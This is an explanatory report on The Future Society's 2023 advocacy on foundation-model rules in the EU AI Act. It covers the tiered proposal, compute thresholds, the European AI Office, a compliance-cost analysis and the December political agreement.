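# The Future Society in 2023: foundation models in the EU AI Act and global AI governance

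## The Future Society and the AI Act before the final negotiations, January to June 2023

The Future Society (TFS) is a non-profit organisation that works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and Europe. In 2023 it pressed the European Union (EU) to include binding rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT in the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. When the final negotiations opened in June 2023, the EU institutions disagreed about whether such models needed their own rules and, if so, which ones. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

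### History, leadership and funding

Nicolas Miailhe co-founded TFS at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2014, according to the biography *Nicolas Miailhe*. InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups that the conservative Capital Research Center publishes, describes TFS as an incubator at the school that later became an independent think tank, with a mission to "align artificial intelligence through better governance". TFS briefs officials, publishes research and runs events. Its largest event is the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and the rule of law that it co-founded in 2019 and that drew over 1,000 participants from 112 countries in 2022. TFS has also advised the governments of Ghana, Tunisia and Rwanda on national AI policy.

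Miailhe was chief executive until December 2023. Nicolas Moës, an economist, led the European work. His OECD profile, *Nicolas Moës*, lists him as director for European AI governance, focused on the drafting of the AI Act and its enforcement mechanisms. He also sat, as a Belgian representative, on the international and European committees that write technical standards for AI. Those seats mattered because the Act leaves much of its technical detail to standards. TFS announced a change of leadership in March 2024, and Moës became executive director.

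TFS was a small organisation that grew quickly. Its tax returns, as reported by InfluenceWatch, show revenue of $996,245 in 2020 and $755,388 in 2021, when its net assets were $156,416. Revenue in 2023, the year of the final negotiations, was almost certainly $2,173,381, nearly three times the 2021 figure. Cause IQ, a database of non-profit filings, lists that total without a year, but two other trackers of tax filings make the year fairly clear. Kindora's *Future Society Inc* puts revenue at $3.4 million in 2024, and Lucido Data's *The Future Society Inc* reports a 57% rise from 2023 to 2024, which implies about $2.2 million for 2023.

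The sources of the money are harder to establish. The largest funder in Kindora's list is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $1.8 million in two grants. Community foundations often make grants at the suggestion of individual donors, so the listing does not show who chose TFS. Kindora also lists $155,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and also lobbied on the AI Act. Kindora gives no years for these grants, so they cannot simply be added to the 2023 budget. The dated grants include $250,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation in 2022, according to InfluenceWatch.

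### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend it separately, and both must agree for it to become law. Once each has adopted a position, small teams from both meet with the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation over the final text. They usually work from a table with the three versions side by side and a fourth column for the compromise. Parliament and the Council then vote on the result, rarely changing anything of substance.

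Timing matters for a group outside the institutions because trilogues are less open than Parliament's committees. The committees publish the amendments before them and debate in public, so an outsider can read a clause and propose a better one, but trilogue drafts circulate privately and reach outsiders mostly through leaks. *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) dates the start of the AI Act trilogues to 14 June 2023 and describes the discussions as still "very fluid" five months later.

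### Models, systems and training compute

Parliament and TFS used different terms, though for most purposes both referred to the same models. Parliament used "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. TFS preferred "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model", the term the final Act uses for a model able to perform a wide range of tasks.

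A model such as GPT-4 is a trained network, while a system such as ChatGPT is a product that adds an interface and filters to a model. The difference matters because other companies can build thousands of systems on one model, and a law can place duties on the maker of the model, the makers of the systems, or both.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For models that process text, a common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six:

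C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). The final Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, its term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times as much as GPT-3. Regulators favor compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before anybody has tested the finished model. But compute measures only the amount of calculation used in training, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act*, an assessment by a Brussels think tank, acknowledges that classification by compute may be imperfect but considers it the best method available.

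### Three starting positions

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *EU AI Act* (2023), systems for hiring or for decisions on welfare benefits counted as high-risk and faced strict obligations, while chatbots and deepfakes were subject only to light transparency rules. The proposal did not address general-purpose AI.

The omission arose because the Commission had modelled the Act on the EU's product-safety rules. Those rules presuppose a product with a specific purpose, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains. A lift or a toy has such a purpose, but a language model that can write poems and rank job applicants does not, so its developer could stay outside the high-risk category. The obligations would then fall on the company that turned the model into a recruitment tool, even though that company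 had not chosen the training data and probably could not inspect it.

ChatGPT made this gap urgent, but some EU governments had noticed it before OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of that year, had circulated draft rules on general-purpose AI in May. The Council adopted its position on 6 December (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *Milestone AI regulation*), too soon after the release to have rethought the law in response. The usual account, that ChatGPT exposed the gap, is therefore less true of the Council than of Parliament. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023, and the Berkman Klein Center treats its release during Parliament's deliberations as a lucky accident of timing.

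The Council proposed extending the existing requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. The Commission would first have 18 months from the law's entry into force to work out how those requirements should apply. The Council made two large exceptions, for providers that in good faith excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions and for small and medium-sized companies. It had thus accepted that upstream developers bear some responsibility, but had postponed deciding most of what they would have to do.

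Parliament went further and regulated the model itself, regardless of its later use. Its plenary adopted that text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Creative Commons' *AI legislation*. The trilogues opened the same day.

### What Article 28b required

Parliament's approach centred on Article 28b, which listed duties that the provider of a foundation model had to fulfil before placing the model on the market. The duties applied whether the provider sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence.

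The first duty required providers to show, through design, testing and analysis, that they had identified and reduced the risks they could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to democracy and the rule of law, or to the environment. They had to do this before and throughout development, and to document the risks they could not remove. The text gave the involvement of independent experts only as an example of an "appropriate" method, so a provider using another such method could have argued that it did not need outside experts.

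The next requirement, on data governance, allowed providers to use only datasets that they had subjected to appropriate controls, in particular checks on whether the sources were suitable and whether they contained biases. If authorities interpreted it strictly, this rule would be hard to meet for a developer that had collected much of the public internet to train its model, but the article did not specify how strictly to interpret it.

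The model also had to reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity over its whole life. Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model produces a given output, and corrigibility is how well they can correct the model. Researchers had no agreed measure of either in 2023. Parliament dealt with this by asking for evaluation, documented analysis and extensive testing, again giving the involvement of independent experts as an example. It also tied every duty to the state of the art, so the required level would rise as methods improved.

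Providers had to follow standards for reducing waste and energy use, but only once such standards existed. They also had to build models so that operators could measure and log each model's energy and resource use.

The remaining general duties were more administrative, but some were demanding. Providers had to write technical documentation and clear instructions so that companies building on the model could meet their own obligations, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. They needed a quality management system, with internal procedures to ensure and record compliance. They also had to register the model in an EU database and describe its data sources, capabilities, limitations, benchmark results, and the computing power and time used to train it. Few leading developers were publishing all of this in 2023. OpenAI, for example, had withheld the size and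 training compute of GPT-4 that March.

Further obligations applied to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Users had to be told that they were dealing with an AI system. Providers had to train and design the model with adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law, without harming freedom of expression. They also had to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

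Article 28b had no tiers, so a university group that released a modest open-source model would face the same list of obligations as OpenAI or Google, although the word "appropriate" left some room to treat them differently. It also did not require a licence. Providers would largely judge their own compliance, and authorities could fine them afterwards. The lack of tiers and licensing left room for the proposal TFS published that autumn, which divided models into three tiers with stricter rules at the top. Another part of Parliament's text contained the beginnings of such a division. Under it, a new European AI Office would issue guidance on what counts as a "large training run" and keep track of the known ones.

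### TFS's work in the spring

According to InfluenceWatch, TFS has worked with EU policymakers since 2018 on subjects including risk and quality management, safety, security and fundamental rights. In 2022 its Athens Roundtable supported *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of ‘Artificial Intelligence’*, in which a transatlantic group of experts argued that opaque AI systems, often used to bypass human agency, threaten fair decision-making and democratic accountability.

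*Giving Agency to the AI Act*, a memo that The Future Society published in April 2023, also dealt with enforcement, which was still under debate. The Commission had proposed to leave supervision mainly to national authorities, with a European board to coordinate them. Parliament's committees, which voted on 11 May, wanted an AI Office as an independent EU body. It would monitor foundation models and advise on them, while national authorities kept most of the power to impose penalties. Under the final Act, the AI Office is instead part of the Commission, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as having "sole authority" to enforce the provisions on GPAI models.

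In May TFS followed the memo with a post on its policy achievements in the AI Act. The post was TFS's own assessment of its success. The Act had not yet been passed, so any achievements up to then were in Parliament's draft, which the plenary had yet to adopt and the Council could reject.

The overlap between TFS's subjects and Parliament's text is weak evidence that TFS influenced it. Article 28b covers risk management and quality management, and TFS had worked on both. But the Commission had already included both in its 2021 requirements for high-risk systems, so Parliament could have copied them from there. TFS was more reserved about its influence in January 2024, when *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (The Future Society, 2024) praised the rules on GPAI models and the AI Office at some length without claiming any part in either.

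## The proposal for three tiers of rules and a European AI Office, September and October 2023

Parliament's Article 28b put the same duties on every foundation model, while the Council's text left most of the duties for later. On 27 September 2023, The Future Society proposed an alternative to both in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, a blueprint for sorting general-purpose AI into three tiers, with more requirements for riskier tiers.

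TFS drew on two years of research, in which it had identified seven challenges that arise mostly in general-purpose and generative AI, including generalisation, concentration of power and misuse. Generalisation is a model's ability to handle tasks and inputs that its training did not include, so a developer cannot test every use before release. Power becomes concentrated when thousands of businesses depend on a few companies for their models. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as using a model to write malware. One kind of rule could hardly address all these challenges. Testing before release may show that a model can help write malware, but it does not limit the market power of the company that owns the model.

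### Why TFS separated models from systems

The Future Society argued that most definitions failed to distinguish between generative AI, foundation models and general-purpose AI. It wanted to separate the models from the generative systems that companies build on them, so that the rules would be proportionate. It counted more than 400 providers of generative AI systems, about 10 providers of cutting-edge models and about 14 of other general-purpose models. Six companies belonged to both groups of model providers, so only about 18 companies were making the models. A single set of rules for "generative AI" would either have burdened hundreds of smaller firms with duties meant for those 18 or been too light to have much effect on the 18.

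Nicolas Moës gave another reason in early November, in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*. He argued that if the law placed no duties on model developers, liability would fall by default on the established European companies that used their models. He called this unfair because the risk arises while the developer designs and trains the model. He also called it counterproductive because the customer cannot change the built-in safeguards, while the developer can update the model after the customer has built a product on it.

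Downstream companies have some control over the risks of the models they use. A bank can filter a model's answers, test them for bias in its lending decisions or switch to another supplier, and it knows its customers better than the developer does. This is a good reason to leave some duties with downstream companies, as TFS did.

### The three tiers

TFS called the cutting-edge models Type II and the other general-purpose models Type I. Generative AI systems formed the lowest tier. Type II models would have to meet all the requirements, Type I models some of them, and generative AI systems fewer still.

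| Tier | Providers in September 2023 | Requirements | Probable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-II GPAI models | about 10 | the full list | GPT-4 |
| Type-I GPAI models | about 14, including 6 that also made Type-II models | part of the list | GPT-3.5 |
| Generative AI systems | more than 400 | a smaller part | ChatGPT |

OpenAI would probably have had something in every tier. GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, would have been Type II and subject to the full list of duties. The older GPT-3.5 would probably have been Type I. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 for free users and GPT-4 for subscribers, was a generative AI system and would have had a shorter set of duties. If a start-up had built a contract-drafting tool on GPT-4, it would have had only the duties of a system provider, despite using a cutting-edge model, and OpenAI would have been responsible for the model.

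Moës told The Innovator that the leading developers refused to set up basic quality management, know-your-customer checks or policies for preventing major accidents, and that they also refused third-party scrutiny. His complaints give some idea of what TFS wanted from them. Compulsory third-party scrutiny would have gone further than Article 28b, which left it optional.

The blueprint also covered enforcement, open-source models, the division of responsibility along the supply chain, and combinations of models. Combinations are difficult for any tiered scheme because a developer can link several modest models into a system more capable than any one of them, and a regulator who classified each model separately would miss it.

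### Training compute as a measure of risk

TFS assigned models to tiers by the generality of their capabilities, which it said predicts "quite well" how risky a model is. This is plausible, because a model that can write code, answer chemistry questions and imitate a person's style can cause harm in more ways than one that only translates, and its faults affect more products. But ranking by generality could put a dangerous model near the bottom. For example, a specialised protein-design model might help somebody make a toxin while being useless for almost everything else.

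Generality is also hard to measure, so TFS proposed to approximate it by training compute. Developers have the figure internally, and they can predict it because compute is a major part of a model's cost. Suppose that a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual formula it will need

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about four times as much as GPT-3. The company therefore knows its tier before training starts and can plan its safety work accordingly. A regulator could check the figure against the company's hardware records, which leaves little room for dispute.

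Compute is a much poorer guide to what the finished model can do. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did clearly better across a wide range of tests, yet a threshold in FLOP would have put both models in the same category.

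The problem tends to grow as methods improve. In a 2024 analysis summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Robust governance for the AI Act*, the legal scholar Claudio Novelli and colleagues saw a trend towards smaller but more powerful models that need fewer operations to train. Developers can also improve a model after training, without adding to its training compute, by connecting it to a search engine or letting it work longer on each answer.

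TFS treated compute as a stand-in, to be updated until better metrics were available. That is a fair answer to the objection that the measure will become outdated, provided that somebody has the legal power to change it. It does not help with a dangerous model that falls below the threshold in the meantime. A regulator needs the power to classify such a model individually, and the developer can then challenge the decision. Novelli and colleagues expected such challenges under the final Act, with disputes that might reach the EU's Court of Justice and allow rich companies to postpone the stricter rules. A numerical threshold in the law therefore keeps some value even after it has become a poor measure of risk, because a company can hardly dispute in court whether its model exceeds it.

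TFS's own summary of the blueprint does not give the boundary between Type I and Type II in FLOP, but the provider counts suggest roughly where it lay. According to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), estimates in August 2024 put eight models above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the final Act. TFS had counted about ten providers in its top tier almost a year earlier, each presumably with at least one model, so that tier was probably wider than the one that became law. The boundary matters because most of the Act's requirements for these models are disclosures, and Stanford CRFM found that the few that go further depend on whether the model counts as a systemic risk.

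AIGI, an AI governance research group at Oxford, later described tiers based on the harm that a system might be expected to cause, with specific mitigations attached to each (AIGI 2025). These tiers could cover a small but dangerous model and exempt a large harmless one. But somebody has to estimate the expected harm, and a developer can contest that estimate much more easily than a count of operations. Regulators would probably do best to use compute to choose which models to examine and evaluations to decide what to require of them, which TFS's position allows.

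### The Spanish presidency's plan

RCG, a Spanish-speaking research group on global catastrophic risks, also proposed tiers in a paper it prepared for the trilogues. RCG wanted a separate class of "frontier models", defined at first by compute, with particularly strict requirements that would also apply to open-source models.

The Commission took up a similar idea less than a week after TFS published its blueprint. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, it orally suggested a "two-tier compromise solution", under which foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and an upper tier would have heavier obligations such as third-party audits. Open Future, a group that promotes open-source technology, had recommended something similar in July, as its *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) pointed out, so the timing is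 little evidence of whose proposal the Commission had read.

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the national governments. On 17 October it circulated possible compromises for the next trilogue, as Euractiv's *EU countries headed to tiered approach on foundation models amid broader compromise* (2023) reported. The presidency's note, which the Council of the EU has published, called them "landing zones" and included no draft legal text.

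European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement by an industry association and three AI companies, summarises the plan. All foundation models would form the lowest tier. Their providers would document each model and its training, evaluate it on benchmarks, and report the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Vetted outsiders would also red-team "very capable" foundation models, which the presidency proposed to define by compute. The remaining tier would cover general-purpose AI systems in wide use, with thresholds based on the number of registered business or retail users.

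The lower two tiers of the Spanish plan correspond fairly closely to TFS's Type I and Type II, and both plans used compute to separate the two. But TFS put all generative AI systems in its lightest tier, regardless of popularity, while the presidency wanted extra rules for the most popular ones. Gulf News compared this at the time to the EU's Digital Services Act, which reserves its strictest controls for the largest online platforms. There is a case for the Spanish version, because a fault in a product with a hundred million users does more damage than the same fault in a product with a thousand, and training compute does not reflect the difference. The number of users is also a better sign of concentrated power, which TFS had listed among its seven challenges.

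### Objections from consumer groups and companies

According to Agence Europe's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*, the European consumer organisation BEUC found the plan's method of allocating obligations "unclear and complex" and expected that only systems from very large companies would face adequate rules. The second objection applies at least as strongly to TFS's blueprint, which gave the fewest duties to more than 400 providers. TFS could answer that most of the risk came from the underlying models, but that answer is weaker for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice because its maker designed it carelessly than it is for dangerous capabilities.

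Google (2023) objected to the criteria in a paper for the negotiators, arguing that if the law needed another tier, it should depend on a model's overall capabilities, measured by evaluating its outputs, and not on compute, users or training data. TFS also regarded compute as a proxy for capability, so the two positions were closer than they might appear. But Google wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to work out the evaluations and mitigation measures, which would have given companies a large say in the tests that decided whether the stricter rules applied to them. Nobody could assign a model to a tier based on its outputs, either, until the developer had a version to test.

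The European AI Forum and its co-signatories, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, issued their statement on 24 October, the day of the trilogue. They did not oppose tiers in principle but rejected compute as the criterion, writing that it has no correlation with capabilities, would need constant updating and would be easy to circumvent. The first claim is wrong as stated, because with similar training methods more compute generally produces a more capable model, which is why developers pay for it. They also defined FLOPS as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, when the relevant quantity is the total number of operations in training. They were right about the need for updating, which TFS had already conceded.

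The signatories had a stronger case when they complained that the presidency had not defined its requirements. The document did not specify how to carry out the evaluations, who would vet the outside testers, or how providers could protect trade secrets. This uncertainty may cost a small company more than the tests themselves.

Their counter-proposal sorted models by openness. Every provider would document its model, training data and evaluations, and carry out internal red-teaming using a method that the AI Office would develop with the industry. Providers that published the model, the documentation on its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Providers of closed models would also need a risk management system and regular external red-teaming before release, and the AI Office would send independent auditors to check on them afterwards.

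Openness is a worse measure of risk than compute, although it does let outsiders find faults. The proposal for closed models was quite demanding, and even a small one would have needed outside testers. An open model as capable as GPT-4 would have needed none, even though its developer could not withdraw it once people had downloaded it. The signatories also made publication subject to protections for intellectual property and business secrets, so a company might have withheld a good deal and still claimed the exemption.

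At the trilogue of 24 October, negotiators agreed on how to classify high-risk systems but, according to Council of the EU records, only explored the options on foundation models and governance. Even so, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models and that an agreement on tiers seemed within reach.

The presidency followed with a draft text on 5 November. The Council and Parliament then disagreed over who should define the most powerful models. According to Taylor Wessing, the Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself. TFS's idea of a replaceable metric fitted the Council's approach better, because the Commission can amend secondary rules faster than legislators can amend a law. Parliament's approach would have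 given companies certainty sooner and left an important political choice to elected representatives.

### A European AI Office

Tiers are of little use unless someone can check which models belong in each and whether their developers comply. In October, The Future Society published *A Blueprint for the European AI Office*. The blueprint addressed the question of enforcement that TFS had raised in its April memo. Moës said TFS's research was about the design and powers of such an office, and he argued for one in his interview with The Innovator.

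Moës mainly argued that oversight should be independent of the companies. He said that developers publicly described their technology as seriously risky and said they welcomed oversight, but then refused third-party scrutiny on the grounds that governments lacked the expertise. He compared this to letting students grade their own homework. An AI Office would address the companies' objection by building up that expertise, and Moës particularly valued the plan to give it a pool of independent researchers for compliance checks.

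Moës wanted enforcement to start before the science was complete. Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had just proposed an international panel to assess AI risks, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Moës called this too weak and compared it to studying a fire in a burning room. The comparison is a little unfair, since an office that evaluates models needs the research such a panel might collect. But he wanted measures against present harms alongside the research, and a panel without powers could not have provided them.

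Moës said that a key question was whether the office needed to be a legal entity independent of other teams in the Commission. RCG proposed an independent body with its own legal personality, which would set the thresholds for frontier models, coordinate evaluations and assess large-scale risks. A separate body is better protected if the Commission wants to both promote and regulate European AI companies. But in late 2023 it would have taken longer to set up than an office inside the Commission.

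Moës pointed to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency as a source of staff. The Commission had created the centre to help enforce the Digital Services Act, and its experts were already vetted and could test models for dangers. He also said the office's funding would have to be independent. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) noted that Parliament's negotiators in the trilogues opposed financing the office through a management fee. A fee would have spared the office from competing for public money each year, but if the companies it supervised paid the fee, the office might have become dependent on them.

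By Moës's account, the Spanish presidency's October plan gave the office a limited role, handling international questions about foundation models and large cross-border cases. National authorities would deal with the rest and turn to the office for advice or when they disagreed. By 7 November, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the presidency had gone further and proposed that the Commission alone investigate and enforce certain obligations on foundation models, on its own initiative or after a complaint. The Commission would also be able to require a provider to give it access to the model. This was close to the outside scrutiny Moës had asked for.

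The Commission set up the office within its own structure in January 2024. One of the office's tasks under the decision was to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating the capabilities of general-purpose models, especially very large ones with systemic risks. If the office succeeds, it will have produced the better metrics that TFS wanted to use instead of compute.

Staffing has remained a concern. The office has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, but they also promote the development and adoption of AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

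## The cost study and the political agreement, November and December 2023

### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

In early November 2023 the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiered rules for foundation models. But at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy came out against any regulation of the models themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* reports that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. France's opposition was a reversal, since it had circulated its own draft rules on general-purpose AI in May 2022.

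The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper on 18 November. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. They therefore proposed that developers of foundation models follow a code of conduct and publish a technical sheet on each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", though authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches.

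France had Mistral AI to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reported that both companies argued publicly that the law should regulate applications, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former digital minister who part-owned and advised Mistral, warned in October that the Act could "kill" the company. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, worried that very large companies would manage to comply while smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha might struggle.

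European business was divided, however. Stanford CRFM noted in a 1 December survey of the positions that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted requirements for foundation models. Most of its members would be building on other companies' models, so they were likely to take on any duties the developers avoided. The creative industries also wanted regulation, mainly to find out what training data developers had used, according to *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023).

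Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, rejected the joint paper outright. He said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping foundation models from the law, as Verfassungsblog (2023) reported.

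The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November. It kept two tiers, but according to TIME the only extra burden on the most powerful models would have been a non-binding code of conduct. Elections to the European Parliament were due in June 2024, so failure to agree in December could have delayed the Act until 2025.

### What TFS calculated

TFS answered the argument about costs just before the last trilogue. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what Parliament's Article 28b would cost the developer of a general-purpose model. TFS chose this article because it was the strictest text under negotiation, so the estimate would be an upper bound. Compliance would cost 0.07% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and 1.34% for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. TFS called these costs negligible and recommended stricter binding duties than those then under discussion,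 for models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP.

The 10^24 case matters most because the percentage is highest there. TFS assumed that the developer would need five extra people for three months to evaluate the model internally. Three would do operations and legal work at €200,000 a year each, and two would be researchers at €424,906 a year each, the highest salary TFS had found in an advertisement by Anthropic. All five would cost about €362,500 for the three months.

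For the external evaluation, TFS assumed ten days of work by outside experts at $3,000 a day, help from the developer's own staff and €30,000 in fixed fees. It also assumed that one model in ten would fail and need a second evaluation, which brought the expected cost to €101,162. Technical documentation and a quality management system would add €360,000, a figure TFS based on the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The total is

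362,500 + 101,162 + 360,000 = €823,662.

On the other side of the comparison, TFS put the investment at €60,683,754. This consisted of €13.5 million for chips, €5.8 million for other hardware, €41.4 million for a year of staff and less than €0.1 million for energy. TFS counted the compliance cost as part of the total, so the share is

823,662 / (60,683,754 + 823,662) = 1.34%.

The arithmetic is correct, and the percentage falls for larger models because the investment grows much faster than the cost of compliance. At 10^26 FLOP, compliance would cost about €1.4 million, less than twice as much as at 10^24, while the investment would be almost €2 billion.

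### Does the result hold?

Staff costs make up two-thirds of the investment in the 10^24 model. TFS calculated this €41.4 million as half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022, and used the same amount for every size of model. That is reasonable for GPT-4, but a company training a model with about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute might well have a much smaller team, which would lower the total investment and raise the 1.34% share. Excluding staff costs entirely would raise it to about 4%. That overcorrects, because building a model requires staff, but it shows how much the result depends on the estimate taken from OpenAI's spending.

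The treatment of chips matters even more. TFS counted the full purchase price, although a developer can use the same chips for its next model or rent them from a cloud company. TFS argued that capital is the bottleneck for a developer, so the burden of compliance should be compared with the capital the developer has to raise. It added that cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough for advanced models and that leading developers tended to buy their own chips. TFS also considered the comparison fair because it saw compliance as an investment too, one that improves a company's reputation and its access to business customers.

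These reasons are fairly good for GPT-4, for which TFS assumed 25,000 chips, but weaker for a 10^24 FLOP model, which would need fewer than 1,200 by TFS's own scaling. A start-up could rent that many chips, and its actual expense would then be the rent.

The choice can be tested against a later estimate. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated the cost of GPT-4 in several ways for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. They estimated that buying the hardware cost $800 million, almost twice as much as TFS had assumed. Counting only the value the hardware lost during the final training run, plus energy, they put the cost at $40 million. With experiments and failed attempts included, they put the hardware cost at $90 million. They consider the purchase price the better measure of barriers to entry and financial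 risk, and the depreciated cost the better measure of the economics of developing models over time.

Both sides in Brussels could therefore have found a number that supported their position. The table applies TFS's compliance costs to each number. Epoch AI did not estimate the cost of a 10^24 FLOP model, so the figures for that model are rough and scale its GPT-4 estimates down in proportion to compute, as TFS did with hardware.

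| Basis of comparison | 10^24 FLOP model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| TFS's total investment | 1.34% | 0.22% |
| TFS's investment without staff | about 4% | 0.25% |
| Whole development with depreciated hardware and staff, from Epoch AI's estimates | 9–12% | 0.6–0.8% |
| Final training run only, from Epoch AI's estimates | about 32% | 2.7% |

The conclusion holds for models of GPT-4's size even if TFS underestimated the cost of compliance by a factor of ten, since that cost would still be only about 2% of TFS's investment figure. Stanford CRFM independently expected the costs for the top tier to be marginal compared with the cost of building such models, although it said it could not estimate them with confidence.

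At 10^24 FLOP, "negligible" is too strong a word for the cost. A well-funded laboratory with a large staff would hardly notice it, but for a small company renting its chips it could be a tenth of the budget for a model. Some of TFS's assumptions do overstate the burden. European salaries are often less than half of those in San Francisco, by TFS's own account, and a company would not need a new quality management system for every model. The total of €823,662 is also less than 0.2% of the $500 million in funding that Aleph Alpha had just announced.

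The study's larger weakness is that it counted only the cost of evaluations, documentation and quality management, on the grounds that developers were already doing much of the rest. But Article 28b also required developers to check the suitability and biases of their training data, which could be expensive for a model trained on much of the internet. TFS also left out the cost of delaying a release or fixing a model that failed its evaluation. It acknowledged that there were no technical standards for Article 28b yet and described its work as back-of-the-envelope calculations. The study is good evidence that testing and paperwork would not stop anyone from building a model like GPT-4, but much weaker evidence that a new European competitor could have complied with the whole article cheaply.

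### The agreement of 8 December

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules on foundation models within the first 22 hours and the rest of the Act late on 8 December. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach to foundation models seemed to have prevailed over the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted. Parliament did get binding rules, but most of the demanding duties apply only to the top tier, whereas Parliament had wanted them for every foundation model.

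*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal analysis, describes the terms of the agreement. All providers of GPAI models must document how they trained and tested their models, and give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

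The agreement adopted the tiered structure TFS had asked for. It separates models from systems and reserves the strictest duties for the most capable models, but the lower tier's duties are light. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called its minimum standards "extremely toothless" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023), published two days after the agreement. He wanted every provider to also meet requirements on cybersecurity, illegal content and safety testing.

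The agreement differed most clearly from TFS's recommendations in its threshold. TFS had recommended stringent duties from 10^24 FLOP, while the agreement presumes systemic risk only above 10^25. By TFS's count, private companies had built ten models above 10^24 FLOP but only two above 10^25, one of them unconfirmed. The lower threshold would have added Anthropic, Baidu, Google and Microsoft to the two companies already covered, OpenAI and Inflection. None of the six was European, so the lower threshold would not have covered any existing model from Mistral or Aleph Alpha, although both companies could expect to cross it as they grew.

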